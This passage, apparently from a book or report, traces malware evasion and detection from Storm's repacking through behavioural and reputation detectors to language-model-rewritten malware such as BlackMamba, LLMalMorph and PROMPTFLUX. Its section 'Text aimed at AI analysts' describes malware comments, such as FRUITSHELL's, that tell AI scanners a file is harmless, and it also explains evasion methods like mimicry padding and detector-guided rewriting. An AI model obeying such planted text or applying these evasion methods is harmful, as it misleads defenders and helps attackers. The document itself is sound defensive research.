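Keeping the engine on the server also ruled out the most reliable ways of building a detector. Stolz had suggested using the engine to work out every decryptor it could produce, and Lakhotia and colleagues had wanted to run a virus's own rules backwards. Analysts studying Storm had no engine to examine, so they could only download its output and guess at the rest. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Storm of the Day (Welcome Member)* warned that even this was risky, because the botnet had responded to people who downloaded too much from infected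 machines by flooding them with traffic.

Mathur and Kapoor, who worked at McAfee, watched thousands of addresses that hosted Tibs files and found that different parts changed at different speeds:

| Part of the file | How often it changed |
|---|---|
| Decryption key, and with it most of the file's bytes | A couple of times an hour |
| The decryptor's instructions | Every couple of days |
| The method of decryption | After a week to more than a month |

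A file hash therefore caught only one file, and a pattern that matched the decryptor but ignored the key worked for a day or two. An emulator could in principle reach the program underneath, which changed only when its authors revised it. To block emulators, Tibs called obscure Windows functions with meaningless inputs and used the resulting error codes as part of the key, so an emulator that returned the wrong code could not decrypt the program.

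Nobody outside the gang knew how much of this was automatic. Mathur and Kapoor thought a signature should at least cover everything the engine could generate by itself, but a person could change the engine at any time. A virus writer of the 1990s could not do that after releasing the virus.

### Half a million files a day

Repacking changed what antivirus companies were counting. The slides for *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection* (Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues, 2005) reproduce Symantec's figures for new viruses and worms, which rose from 445 in the first half of 2002 to 7,360 in the second half of 2004. Symantec reported 711,912 unique threats for 2007. *Malware Avalanche Still Gaining Momentum* (Hines, 2008) gives the increase over 2006 as 468 per cent, which implies a 2006 total of about 125,000.

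Storm accounted for many of these. The email security company Commtouch told eWeek that it had blocked more than 5,000 distinct variants in the first four days, and Prince (2007), in *Commtouch*, reports that the attackers later released over 7,000 in one day. F-Secure's detections doubled in 2007 to half a million, but Help Net Security's *Amount of malware grew by 100% during 2007* reports no truly new malware technologies that year. One program repacked every minute yields 1,440 files a day, so the totals reflect the use of packers more than the number of people writing malware.

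The numbers have kept growing. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025) reports an average of 500,000 malicious files found a day in 2025, 7 per cent more than the year before. Companies count differently, but at that rate it would take about a day and a half to reach Symantec's total for all of 2007. AV-TEST's *Malware* notes that many of the files don't last long.

### What Storm's machines had in common

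Storm's infected machines had to find one another, so some things about them had to stay the same. They had no central server that defenders could shut down. Instead, each machine searched a file-sharing network for one of 32 keys, which it calculated from the date and a random number between 0 and 31. The controllers knew the keys in advance and left information under them for the machines to find.

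Holz and colleagues collected the keys without understanding the formula. They ran the bot on a monitored machine, recorded the key it searched for, restored the machine to a clean state and started again. If all 32 keys are equally likely, it takes about 130 runs on average to see every one. Setting the machine's clock forward revealed the keys for future days. If the attackers changed the formula, the researchers would only have to repeat the runs.

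The keys helped to identify infected machines. They also offered a way to cut those machines off from their controllers. Anybody could publish under a key, so a defender could add so much junk that the bots no longer found the real entries. Enright and colleagues say this worked very well in tests. In October 2007 Storm's developers began encrypting the messages, but they still didn't check who had sent them, so the weakness remained.

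Storm also had an accidental invariant. Its random-number generator was badly flawed, so the identifiers of its machines followed a pattern. Enright and colleagues used this pattern to tell real bots from the many fake ones that researchers were by then running on the network.

These methods depended on one botnet's design. To handle half a million files a day, antivirus companies needed to look for features that many kinds of malware shared, and they pursued four general approaches.

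### Heuristic rules

A heuristic rule is a rule of thumb about what malicious files look like. The scanner might add points for an odd file size, an unusual arrangement of sections or a request for functions that ordinary programs rarely use, and raise an alarm if the total passes a threshold. The obscure Windows functions that Tibs used against emulators could serve as a clue, and so could the packer as a whole. Florio and Ciubotariu report that some scanners caught most Tibs files by recognising the packer, regardless of what it contained. This was fairly safe because only its creators used Tibs, whereas flagging a commercial packer would also flag the legitimate software packed with it.

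Mathur and Kapoor tested 26 scanners on 60 Tibs files collected over about a month. They scanned each file as soon as they downloaded it, using the newest signatures available. Heuristics produced far more detections than exact signatures did, and no company's exact signatures caught the files consistently. Because all 60 files were malicious, the test could not measure false positives, which Mathur and Kapoor considered the main risk of heuristics.

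### Watching what a program does

A program has to make requests to the operating system, called system calls, to do almost anything that affects the outside world, such as opening a file or sending data. Repacking a program changes its bytes but not the system calls it makes once it is running.

*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) defined a program's normal behaviour by the short sequences of system calls it makes, much as an immune system learns to recognise the body's own cells. If a program always makes the calls open, read, write, close, its normal sequences of three are open–read–write and read–write–close. If an intruder takes over the program and makes it start another program after the read, the calls become open, read, execute, write, close. None of the three resulting sequences is in the record of normal behaviour, so a single foreign call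 produces several mismatches.

In early experiments, the method detected several common break-ins through sendmail, a mail server, and lpr, a printing program. *Learning Patterns from Unix Process Execution Traces for Intrusion Detection* (1997) describes a follow-up in which software learned rules from normal and abnormal runs of sendmail, then distinguished the two without error in the test set. But a record of normal behaviour is useful only for a program the defender already runs, and a file that has just arrived by email has no such record.

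For unfamiliar programs, the defender can instead describe what malware does. Christodorescu and colleagues built a template-matching tool that did this without running the file. They reasoned that an attacker who rewrites the code must preserve at least some of its behaviour.

*Effective and Efficient Malware Detection at the End Host* (Kolbitsch, Comparetti and colleagues, 2009) describes a detector that watches running programs and follows data from one system call to the next. A mail worm, for instance, reads its own file, encodes the contents and sends the result to a mail server. Plenty of harmless programs read files and send email, but few mail out copies of themselves. Extra calls between the reading and the sending make no difference, because the detector checks whether the data sent came from the data read.

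The system learned from 300 samples of six malware families. It detected 92 per cent of new samples that belonged to variants it had already seen, but only 64 per cent of all new samples from those families. It raised no false alarms on a handful of common applications. Behaviour evidently changed less than bytes did, but it still varied within a family.

### File reputation

Each repacking of Storm produces a new file that few people have. An antivirus company with millions of customers can detect this rarity because its software reports which files are on which machines. A popular browser is on millions of machines, while a minute-old Storm file might be on ten.

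Symantec built a system called Polonium on this idea (Chau, Nachenberg and colleagues, 2011). It represents files and machines as a network, with a link wherever a machine has reported a file. It starts with files already known to be good or bad and an estimate of how well each machine's owner keeps it free of malware, then passes this information along the links. A file found mostly on badly kept machines gets a lower score, as does a machine with many bad files, and the process repeats until the scores settle.

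The network covered about 48 million machines and 900 million files. Among files that at least four machines had reported, Polonium identified 87 per cent of the malware at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Used alongside Symantec's other methods, it raised their detection rate by ten percentage points. Its false-positive rate was ten times the limit Symantec set for its signatures, so the score was better suited to supporting other evidence than to identifying malware on its own.

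Reputation puts the malware's author in a difficult position, because a signature will catch a file that stays the same, while a file that changes for every victim is unknown and therefore suspicious. But a program that a company has just written for its own accounts department is equally unknown. There is also little evidence for judging a file that only one machine has reported, which is why Polonium's results leave out the rarest files.

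Commtouch recommended a similar approach to email. Some administrators had blocked all programs sent as attachments in response to Storm, though roughly half of the programs in circulation were legitimate. Commtouch's Rebecca Herson told Prince that people normally send a legitimate program to one person or a small group, so a program sent to a great many people at once is suspicious. Together, these methods make malware stand out because each version of the file is rare but the mailing that carries it is huge.

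### Learned classifiers

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases into groups. It learns which features matter and how much weight to give each, whereas people write heuristic rules by hand.

Anderson and Roth (2018) published EMBER, a public collection of data on 1.1 million Windows programs. They described each program by features such as its size, its sections, the functions it requests and how often each byte value occurs. Their malware classifier consists of many small decision trees. Each tree asks a few yes-or-no questions about the features and gives a score, and later trees correct the errors of earlier ones. Anderson and Roth trained it on 600,000 programs and tested it on 200,000 that had appeared later. It caught about 93 per cent of the malware at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and about 98 per cent at 1 per cent.

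Because the test programs were newer than the training programs, these results are some evidence of how well the classifier detects malware it has never seen, but weaker evidence of how well it detects malware whose author had access to it. In 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber found that adding text from a video game to malicious files got most of them past a classifier sold by Cylance. The text had no effect on what the files did, but the classifier had learned to associate it with harmless software.

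### False alarms, delays and mimicry

Because so few files are malicious, a detector with an error rate of only 0.1 per cent on harmless files can still raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a company checks a million files, of which 100 are malware, with a detector as good as Anderson and Roth's. It finds 93 of the 100 but also flags about 1,000 harmless files, so someone has to check almost eleven false alarms for each real one. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more malware.

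Behavioural detection is also difficult because few actions are harmful in themselves. Ransomware encrypts a user's files, and so does some backup software. An intruder with an administrator's stolen password can use the administrator's everyday tools, and the system calls will look the same.

Malware may also do nothing while someone is watching. Earlier viruses waited for a certain date or an Internet connection, and an attacker who controls a server can set even narrower conditions. Storm's websites checked each visitor's browser version and attacked only versions with known flaws. Holz and colleagues had to visit with eight browser versions to see what the sites did.

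Behavioural detection also takes time, and a program may have deleted files or sent out passwords before the detector has enough data to classify it. Somayaji (2002), in *Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis*, dealt with this by slowing suspicious programs instead of stopping them. The system, pH, used Forrest's short sequences and delayed a program's calls for longer the more unusual its recent ones had been. As with Williamson's throttle, a brief false alarm caused little more than a pause, while a real attack became very slow.

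The same year, Wagner and Soto (2002) showed in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* how an attacker could avoid even the delay. They took an existing attack on a file server and padded it with system calls that had no effect, choosing them so that every short sequence of calls also occurred in the server's normal operation. By their analysis, pH would have detected no anomaly. Such padding doesn't evade a detector that tracks the flow of data, but an attacker may be able to divide the attack among several programs so that no single one shows the whole pattern.

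Mimicry does have limits. The padded attack had to be written for one particular server and its record of normal behaviour, which an attacker can't imitate without knowing roughly what it contains. Some goals may also be impossible to reach through normal-looking sequences. Resembling normal behaviour is difficult for an attack, just as resembling ordinary software's code was difficult for NGVCK's viruses.

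### Endpoint products in 2026

Current products combine all these methods. Many companies use endpoint detection and response software, which records what programs do on each computer, alerts security staff and can stop a program or undo its changes. One such product, Elastic Defend, uses machine learning and behavioural analysis, according to AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test* (2026).

AVLab, a Polish testing organisation, included it in a test of 12 products against 334 malware samples collected from the live Internet. AVLab's *Recent Results in January 2026* (2026) reports that the products blocked an average of 100 per cent of the malware and took an average of 2.11 seconds per sample. When AVLab let the malware run for analysis, each sample made an average of 111 harmful changes to Windows, so even a short delay can matter.

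The result is impressive, but it is limited evidence about behavioural detection. AVLab lists 84 per cent for protection at the web layer, where a product can block a download, and only 2 per cent for defence at runtime, so most samples were apparently blocked before they ran. The test was also small. A product that stopped all 334 samples could still, at 95 per cent confidence, miss up to 0.9 per cent of similar malware, and 0.9 per cent of Kaspersky's half a million files a day would be 4,500.

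Stopping a file is also easier than noticing an intruder who is already inside. Kaspersky, which sells detection services, found that in 2025 more than half of high-severity incidents in organisations went unnoticed for over 90 days (CNews, *«Лаборатория Касперского»: в 2025 году свыше половины инцидентов высокой критичности в организациях*, 2026). The two findings are compatible, because an intruder working with stolen passwords and ordinary tools may leave no malicious file for a product to block.

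### Text aimed at AI analysts

Many defenders now pass suspicious files to a language model, which reads the text in them and gives a verdict or explains the code to an analyst. In response, some malware authors put messages to the model in their files. The first known example is FRUITSHELL, a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It opens with a two-line comment that describes the file to AI systems as a harmless prime number generator, but it contains no code for generating primes.

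The comment has no effect when the script runs. It can work only if the model treats a sentence inside the file as an instruction from the analyst. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) reports that Cisco Talos collected 84 samples from four malware families that used such text between January 2025 and July 2026. In tests, the best techniques turned the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35 per cent of runs. That is unreliable for an attacker, but adding a comment takes almost no effort, and one failure in three would alarm a defender who relied on the model alone.

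Fetterman recommends building analysis tools so that a model treats text from a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. Scanners can also look for this text, since the attacker has to leave it unencrypted for the model to read. Talos found FRUITSHELL's comment copied word for word in nine other scripts by at least four actors, so an ordinary signature would have caught them all. An attacker could easily reword the comment, but a program has little legitimate reason to include any message telling an AI system that it is harmless.

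## BlackMamba and after: testing the claim that language models can rewrite malware endlessly

Attackers can use language models to write malware, just as defenders use them to analyze suspicious files. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and by March 2023 two security companies had announced "polymorphic" malware built on OpenAI's models. They used the word loosely, because a language model can write the whole program from scratch each time, which is closer to what antivirus researchers call metamorphic.

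### The demonstrations of 2023

The first example came from CyberArk, an identity management security company (Information Trust Institute, *Can ChatGPT write malware?*). On 17 January 2023, its *Chatting Our Way Into Creating a Polymorphic Malware* (Shimony and Tsarfati, 2023) described a program that would periodically ask ChatGPT for new code, such as a file-encryption routine, and run whatever came back. The harmful parts would arrive as text and differ each time. Shimony and Tsarfati also had the model rewrite one routine and listed two versions, which did the same job by calling different Windows functions.

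Shimony and Tsarfati wrote that such malware "can easily evade security products", but they did not name any product they had tested it against or give a detection rate. They acknowledged that the model could not test its own code, so the attacker's server would have to check each piece before the malware used it. Press coverage made stronger claims. ITPro's *Security experts develop method of generating 'highly evasive' polymorphic malware using ChatGPT* reported that "most anti-malware products" missed it, and the full headline of Goldman's *ChatGPT’s Dark Side* (2023) included the phrase "An Endless Supply of Polymorphic Malware".

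On 7 March HYAS (2023) released BlackMamba, a keylogger, or program that records what a person types. According to SentinelOne's *BlackMamba ChatGPT Polymorphic Malware*, a harmless-looking program contacted OpenAI when it ran, received newly written keylogging code and ran it in memory without saving it to disk. HYAS hoped that traffic to a well-known AI company would look innocent and that no two copies of the code would match. It claimed that existing endpoint security products might be unable to detect the result. HYAS was also selling a protection platform, and Brilliance Security Magazine's *HYAS Foresees Future Havoc to Help Thwart It With “EyeSpy” PoC* links BlackMamba and its successor, EyeSpy, to research for that platform.

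In both designs, the program that requested the code could stay the same from victim to victim, and only the code it received had to vary. *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (Hortea, Varlese and colleagues, 2026) points out that work of this kind had assumed a high degree of variation without measuring it.

### What the sceptics replied

Marcus Hutchins, a malware researcher known for stopping the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, answered CyberArk the following month in MalwareTech's *A Realistic Look at Implications of ChatGPT for Cybercrime* (2023), calling the claims "either misleading or false". He wrote that the example code didn't work and that the scheme depended on OpenAI not noticing and blocking it. The code was in Python, which Windows doesn't run by itself. Packaging it as a Windows program would put the same loader around every version, so rewriting the code inside would achieve no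 more than changing an encryption key. Criminals could already pay "crypting services" to disguise their malware more effectively.

Hutchins added that modern products rely on emulation and behavioural detection, and that polymorphism doesn't affect either. The second claim is too strong for emulation, because Storm's packer was built to defeat emulators.

SentinelOne, which sells a competing endpoint product, argued that BlackMamba combined old techniques. Attackers had long hidden their traffic among visits to services such as Dropbox and kept their code in memory. On 16 March SentinelOne (2023) published a video in which its product stopped a keylogger written by ChatGPT. The video shows nothing about BlackMamba, because SentinelOne made the sample itself by manually copying code from ChatGPT into a program, and a single sample chosen by a vendor is weak evidence in any case.

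The objection that language models struggle to produce working code has weakened. Hutchins told CyberScoop that it took three hours to get one working piece of code out of ChatGPT. Three years later, 79 of the first 100 programs in Hortea and colleagues' experiment needed no retries, even though each had four parts. The doubt about whether attackers need a language model is harder to dismiss. In an April 2026 interview for the security company Expel (Finch, 2026, *AI malware*), Hutchins still maintained that self-rewriting code was a solved problem and that good tools for it were on sale in underground markets. Hutchins also said that models tend towards the most common way of doing something, which in malware is the way products detect most often.

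### Unit 42 and the rewritten scripts

In December 2024, Unit 42, the research group of another security company, Palo Alto Networks, published *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t*. The researchers thought language models were poor at writing malware from scratch, so they tested rewriting instead. They had a model rewrite malicious scripts in JavaScript, the language that web pages run, each in several ways. Their software discarded any version that behaved differently from the original, kept the one that Palo Alto's own detector rated least suspicious, and tried the remaining kinds of rewriting on that. Across a few hundred scripts, the detector's verdict changed from malicious to harmless 88 per cent of the time.

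Three rounds of rewriting lowered the detector's score for one password-stealing script from almost 1 to below 0.01. The rewrites removed spaces, split up pieces of text and renamed variables. On VirusTotal, a website that runs a file through dozens of antivirus engines, thirteen engines flagged the original script, but none flagged the rewritten version, even four days later.

Ordinary obfuscation tools can make all three of those edits. Unit 42 argued that such tools leave recognisable traces because they change every script in a predefined way, while a model's versions look more natural. In a comparison on randomly chosen scripts, the randomness of the text in the model's versions was closer to that of the originals than the ordinary tool's was. But Unit 42 did not report how often the ordinary tool fooled the detector, so the 88 per cent has no baseline. The figure also assumes that the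 attacker can read the detector's score after every edit, much like a virus writer with a copy of the scanner.

The software discarded any script whose behaviour had changed, so a detector that ran the scripts would have recorded the same actions in every version. Unit 42 recommended this kind of detection inside the browser in later work on scripts that a model writes while the page is open.

The researchers also used the same rewriting to improve the detector. They generated 10,000 new versions of phishing scripts from 2021 and earlier and added them to its training data. Its detection rate on real scripts from 2022 onwards rose by 10 per cent, and Palo Alto put the retrained detector into a product. The Hacker News' *AI to Generate 10,000+ Malware Variants* (2024) wrongly presented these 10,000 scripts as a result of the attack.

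### LLMalMorph: ten programs, 618 variants

*LLMalMorph* (Akil, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested larger programs. A model rewrote the source code of ten pieces of Windows malware, from 230 to about 8,000 lines long, one function at a time, and a person repaired whatever did not compile. The model had 22 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and ran on a single graphics card. It was open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it without the developer's servers.

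Of the 618 variants, 449 triggered fewer VirusTotal engines than the original had. The averages for seven of the ten samples were:

| Sample | Engines that flagged the original | Average for its variants | Share of less-detected variants that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exeinfector | 72.0% | 40.7% | 75% |
| RansomWar | 65.7% | 50.3% | 56% |
| HiddenVNC | 76.5% | 64.7% | 75% |
| Dexter | 83.0% | 72.2% | 67% |
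| Fungus | 73.6% | 63.2% | 31% |
| Conti | 65.3% | 63.7% | 20% |
| Babuk | 71.8% | 70.3% | 30% |

The average detection rate fell by 10 to 12 percentage points for three of the more complex samples. It barely changed for Conti and Babuk, two well-known kinds of ransomware, and most of the variants that escaped some engines no longer worked properly. Some rewrites were detected more often than the originals. On Hybrid Analysis, a similar service, one attempt to obscure Exeinfector raised its detection rate from 27 to 41 per cent, possibly because the model had added an anti-debugging trick that scanners already recognised.

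An average over VirusTotal's engines is also a poor guide to how well antivirus products protect people. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that most of ten leading products resisted malware altered by other automatic tools, while certain engines on VirusTotal missed it fairly consistently. With 70 engines, a fall of ten percentage points means that seven stopped detecting the file, and few people may use those seven. The same caution applies to an earlier test, summarised in *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025), in which the language model GPT-3 produced thousands of variants. Some were detected by "as few as 4 out of 55" engines, but that is the lowest count, not the average.

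To decide whether a variant still worked, Akil and colleagues recorded the requests it made to Windows and found the longest series of them that also appeared, in the same order, in the original's record:

score = length of the longest shared series / length of the original's record

If the original makes requests A, B, C, D and a variant makes A, X, B, C, D, all four original requests appear in order and the score is 1. If the variant makes A, C, B, D, the longest series the two share in order has three requests and the score is 0.75. A variant had to score at least 0.96 to count as working. Every variant that passed therefore made nearly the same requests in the same order as the original. A behavioural detector could look for that sequence, but the engines in the test relied mainly on static detection.

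The language model's advantage over older methods was small. Akil and colleagues ran Malguise, a tool that alters compiled programs without a language model, on four of the samples. Fewer engines caught Malguise's version of Fungus than caught the model's variants on average. On the other three samples, the model's variants did better by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The comparison is rough because Malguise made only one version of each sample and targeted one particular classifier.

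That classifier did worse than the antivirus engines against some kinds of rewriting. In its worst result, 91 per cent of Babuk's variants got past it. But it had recognised only four of the ten original programs, and no variant got past it in 15 of the 24 combinations of sample and rewriting style.

### Two hundred programs that do the same thing

In May 2026, Hortea and colleagues directly measured how much the generated code varies, which detection rates don't show. They used Anthropic's commercial model Claude Opus 4.6 to write a data-stealing program in Lua, a small programming language. One part found certain files, a second encrypted them, a third sent them to a server, and a main script ran the three in order.

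They made 200 such programs, all in a closed environment. For the first 100, they specified only what each part had to do. For the other 100, they also asked the model to vary the code and gave it a record of how earlier versions had worked. A second copy of the model wrote tests for the first three parts, and the first copy corrected any errors. Finally, a fixed script ran the whole program and checked that the data reaching a mock server decrypted to the original files, so every program in the comparison worked.

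To measure how different two programs were, the researchers turned each into a tree. For the line x = a + b, the equals sign is at the top, x and the plus sign are below it, and a and b are below the plus sign. The distance between two trees is the smallest number of single-node insertions, deletions and changes that turns one into the other, adjusted for size:

structural distance = edits needed / nodes in the larger tree

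Replacing the plus sign in x = a + b with a minus sign is one edit in a tree of five nodes, so the distance is 0.2. Extending the line to x = a + b + c takes two insertions and gives seven nodes, so the distance is about 0.29.

| Part of the program | Average distance, no variety requested | Average distance, variety requested | Left unclustered, variety requested | Patterns needed to catch all 100, variety requested |
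|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding files | 0.35 | 0.38 | 93% | 2 |
| Encrypting | 0.38 | 0.43 | 88% | 2 |
| Sending | 0.24 | 0.26 | 2% | 1 |
| Main script | 0.09 | 0.38 | 90% | 1 |

The model's code varied a good deal without any instruction to vary it. Its 100 encryption routines ranged from 60 to 305 lines. But the routines also had a lot in common, as Hutchins would have predicted. Of the encryption routines, 89 were Feistel networks, a standard cipher design. All 100 sending routines used the same network protocol, data encoding and ten-second time limit.

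When the researchers asked for variety, every encryption routine had a different design, and any two differed in at least about a quarter of their structure. The main script changed most. Nearly every version processed the stolen files in a different order, often based on an obscure number sequence. In the sending routine, the model mostly replaced one repeated approach with another. It used a new encoding in 92 of the 100 programs and sent the data in small pieces in 99.

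### Why clustering failed and signatures worked

Antivirus companies receive too many files to study each one, so they use software to group similar files into families. Hortea and colleagues tried a common method, which forms a cluster wherever enough programs lie within a certain distance of one another and leaves the rest unclustered. When the researchers had asked for variety, the method left 88 to 93 per cent of the programs unclustered for three of the four parts. Without that request, it still left 91 per cent of the file-finding routines unclustered.

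These percentages depend heavily on the distance allowed. The researchers' procedure chose the distance that best separated the clusters, 0.125 for the file-finding routines and 0.35 for the sending routines. The first is far below the average distance between the programs and the second is well above it, which partly explains the contrast between 93 and 2 per cent. A larger allowed distance might have put most of the file-finding routines in one family.

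Hortea and colleagues also used a model that turns each program's code into a list of numbers, so that programs with similar functions get similar lists. For three of the four parts, the lists for all 100 deliberately varied versions fell into one cluster. This could help defenders, because a detector needs a measure on which all the copies look alike, but it depends on how far harmless Lua programs lie from the cluster, which the researchers didn't measure. They treat the clustering as a problem for defenders because the model can't tell the variants apart.

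Plain signatures did much better. The researchers split the code into tokens, which are single words and symbols, and searched for runs of up to ten tokens that many programs shared. One pattern matched all 100 versions of the sending routine, and one matched all 100 main scripts, whether or not the researchers had asked for variety. The other two parts each needed at most three patterns. Because the four parts are distributed together, a match in any of them exposes the whole program.

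Hortea and colleagues call this variety "wide but shallow". The model invented new ciphers but kept the same interfaces between components, such as the file names, the name of the sending function and the order of its arguments.

The model kept the names because the experimenters had specified these connections in advance, and a program that changed them would have failed the tests. The result shows that a scanner can use fixed names when they exist, but it does not show that a model is unable to vary them. Names are easy to change, as the clones of nVIR B showed. Hortea and colleagues expect the weakness to disappear if a model writes the program in one piece, with no fixed connections between separate files, but they did not test such programs.

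The result is hard to apply outside the laboratory for two further reasons. The researchers excluded patterns made up entirely of standard Lua words, to avoid false positives, but gave no false-positive rate for the rest. They also studied only static detection. All 200 programs read a set of files, encrypted them and sent them to a server, so a detector that followed the data from one step to the next might have caught them however their code was written.

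### A language model compared with a mutation engine

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that signatures should be harder to build for malware rewritten by a language model than for malware rewritten by a classical engine, because even an engine that rewrites its whole virus follows rules, while a model does not. The paper doesn't test this argument, but the later measurements allow a rough comparison.

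| | Classical engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Instructions, their order and junk code | Also the method, such as the choice of cipher |
| Extent of variety | Billions of decryptors for MtE | No sign of running out after 100 programs |
| Cost of a copy | Almost nothing | Roughly 40 cents to a dollar or slightly more |
| Reliability | Depends on bugs in the engine | 21 to 37 per cent of programs needed extra attempts |
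| Testing | Mainly of the engine | Of every copy |
| What an analyst can study | The engine's rules, if the virus carries them | The output |

The evidence on variety does not show that language models can rewrite malware endlessly. When Hortea and colleagues compared each new program with all the earlier ones, the average distance fell only slightly over 100 programs. This suggests that an attacker could generate a hundred varied copies, but it is little evidence that they could generate a million.

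The reported cost of a working program is 41 cents without a request for variety and 73 cents with one. These figures assume a discount for text the model has already processed. At list prices, they are 44 cents and $1.16. The figures also seem to cover only the copy of the model that wrote the programs. The copy that wrote the tests accounted for about 44 per cent of all calls. If its calls cost as much on average as the other copy's, the discounted totals would be about 73 cents and $1.29.

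At 73 cents per file, this is cheap for an attack on one chosen company but expensive for mass mailing. Generating a new file every minute, Storm's fastest rate, would cost about $1,050 a day, while a packer does it for practically nothing. Hutchins's point about existing tools still holds for an attacker who only needs a new file hash for each victim. A model is more useful when the program under the packing also has to change, because the attacker no longer has to write something like Simile's 14,000 lines of code to change it.

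The need to test each rewrite is a handicap. If malware had a model rewrite its code in every generation without testing the result, and each rewrite had a 79 per cent chance of working, only 9 per cent of the lines of descent would survive ten generations. The true chance of success may be higher, because faulty tests caused some of the retries in the experiment. Hortea and colleagues avoided the build-up of errors by having the model write every program from the same specification instead of from the previous copy.

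Testing also gives defenders something to look for, because whatever a test checks will be the same in every copy that passes. In the three experiments, the tests preserved the scripts' actions, the order of requests to Windows, and the delivery of encrypted files to a server. An attacker can loosen a test to allow more variety, but then more of the copies may fail to do what the attacker wants.

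Even without fixed rules, a model may have a recognisable style. In the interview with Finch, Hutchins described identifying the model behind one government-backed group's malware from the emojis it put in the comments and messages. This method works only where the source code survives, because compiling removes most such traces. An attacker who knows about the habit can also delete the emojis.

### Models small enough to carry

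Both 2023 demonstrations depended on OpenAI, which could have closed the account. A program that carried its own model would avoid this, so Hortea and colleagues also tested seven open-weight models with between 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters. They asked each model to write only the file-finding routine. The five smallest never produced a working one, the second largest succeeded in 0.5 per cent of attempts, and the largest succeeded in 5.1 per cent (126 of 2,480).

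The largest of these models produced more structurally varied code than Claude, with an average distance of 0.45. The researchers traced this to stray text in the middle of the code, calls to functions that don't exist and unfinished blocks. These errors raise the distance because it measures any difference between programs.

They concluded in May that local models were not a practical option. This was too broad even then, because none of the seven models had more than 1.5 billion parameters, and Akil and colleagues had used a local model almost fifteen times that size, though with human help. In October the same four researchers overturned the result even for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (Hortea, Romano and colleagues, 2026) specified the task differently, and the model then produced working code within five tries almost every time,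 both for listing files and for a simple backdoor. At the earlier success rate, at least one of five independent tries would have worked about 23 per cent of the time.

These were single tasks, much smaller than the four-part program that Claude wrote. Hortea and colleagues still think such models need too much computing power for widespread use in malware, but that this may become less of an obstacle as small models improve.

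## PROMPTFLUX: malware that asks a language model to rewrite it

Security companies built the 2023 demonstrations, which asked a model only for their harmful parts. In early June 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group found a script by an unknown author that was meant to have a model rewrite its entire code. The group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described it that November under the name PROMPTFLUX.

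PROMPTFLUX is written in VBScript, a scripting language for Windows. It opens a decoy installer to keep the user occupied and prompts Gemini, Google's language model, for code that would help it avoid antivirus software. Google found several versions, one of which prompted Gemini every hour to rewrite the entire script.

A script that did this successfully would be metamorphic, but it would carry a written request instead of a mutation engine like the one that made up most of Simile. Storm's attackers had also moved their engine out of the malware, but they kept it on a server they controlled. PROMPTFLUX relied on a model that belonged to Google, which wanted to stop the malware.

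### An unfinished program

Google classified PROMPTFLUX as experimental. In one version, its author had disabled the function that would replace the script with its successor, but the script still logged Gemini's answers to a file. The malware also limited how often it could call Gemini. It tried to spread by copying itself to removable drives and shared network folders, but Google concluded that in its current state it could not compromise a victim's device or network. Google could not link it to a known group, but the file names suggested that financially motivated criminals hoped to trick a wide range of people into opening it.

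Google did not report any copy that had survived a series of rewrites. Survival would have been hard to achieve without testing each rewrite. If PROMPTFLUX replaced itself every hour and 99 per cent of rewrites worked, only 18 per cent of its copies would still be running after a week.

### What every version had to keep

The hourly request instructed Gemini to preserve the decoy installer, the access key and the code for requesting the next version. An access key is a string of characters that lets a provider identify the account behind a request. A copy that lost the key or the code that used it could never change again, so both had to remain invariant across rewrites.

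Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* reports that Google researchers found PROMPTFLUX by searching files uploaded to VirusTotal for code that called Gemini. The malware's developer kept uploading new versions, probably to see which antivirus engines caught them, and so supplied the researchers with samples.

The author could have hidden the key by encoding it differently in each copy. But the script would have to decode the key before using it, just as a polymorphic virus has to decrypt its body, so an emulator or a monitor on the machine could still catch it. A network filter could detect that the machine was contacting Gemini, but many legitimate programs do that too, and encryption would normally hide the key and the request from the filter.

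### Searching for keys and requests

SentinelLABS, the research arm of SentinelOne, ran a broader search covering several AI companies. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro explain in *LABScon25 Replay* that each company's keys have a recognisable structure. OpenAI's, for example, contain an encoded identifier. A single pattern can therefore match any customer's key, much as a wildcard signature matches many versions of a virus.

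A year-long search of VirusTotal turned up more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Paganini (2025) reports in *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* that most of these files were harmless programs in which developers had left a key. A key by itself is therefore a poor signature. The researchers also searched programs for stored requests and had a language model judge whether each one seemed malicious.

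The search uncovered MalTerminal, a program that lets its operator choose between ransomware and a remote-control tool and then has OpenAI's GPT-4 write the code. It calls an OpenAI address that was already outdated by early November 2023. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers therefore thought MalTerminal was written before then, which would make it the oldest known malware of this kind. They found no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack.

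A request can be judged by its text only if the text shows what the request is for. The malware HONESTCUE, which Google first saw in September 2025, sends Gemini a request for a short program that downloads a file and runs it. Plenty of legitimate software does the same, and Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) that anyone who didn't know where the request came from would be unlikely to call it malicious. Once an analyst had captured a sample, the exact wording of the request could still serve as an ordinary signature.

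### Programs that ask for something else

News reports often group PROMPTFLUX with other malware that calls a language model, but most of these programs leave their own code alone:

| Program | What it asks the model for | Does it rewrite itself? | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | A new version of the script | Designed to | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL, or LAMEHUG | Commands for collecting information | No | Attacks on Ukraine |
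| PromptLock | Scripts that find, steal and encrypt files | No | University prototype |
| HONESTCUE | Code for its next stage | No | Probably a proof of concept |
| PromptSpy | Where to tap on a phone's screen | No | Uncertain |

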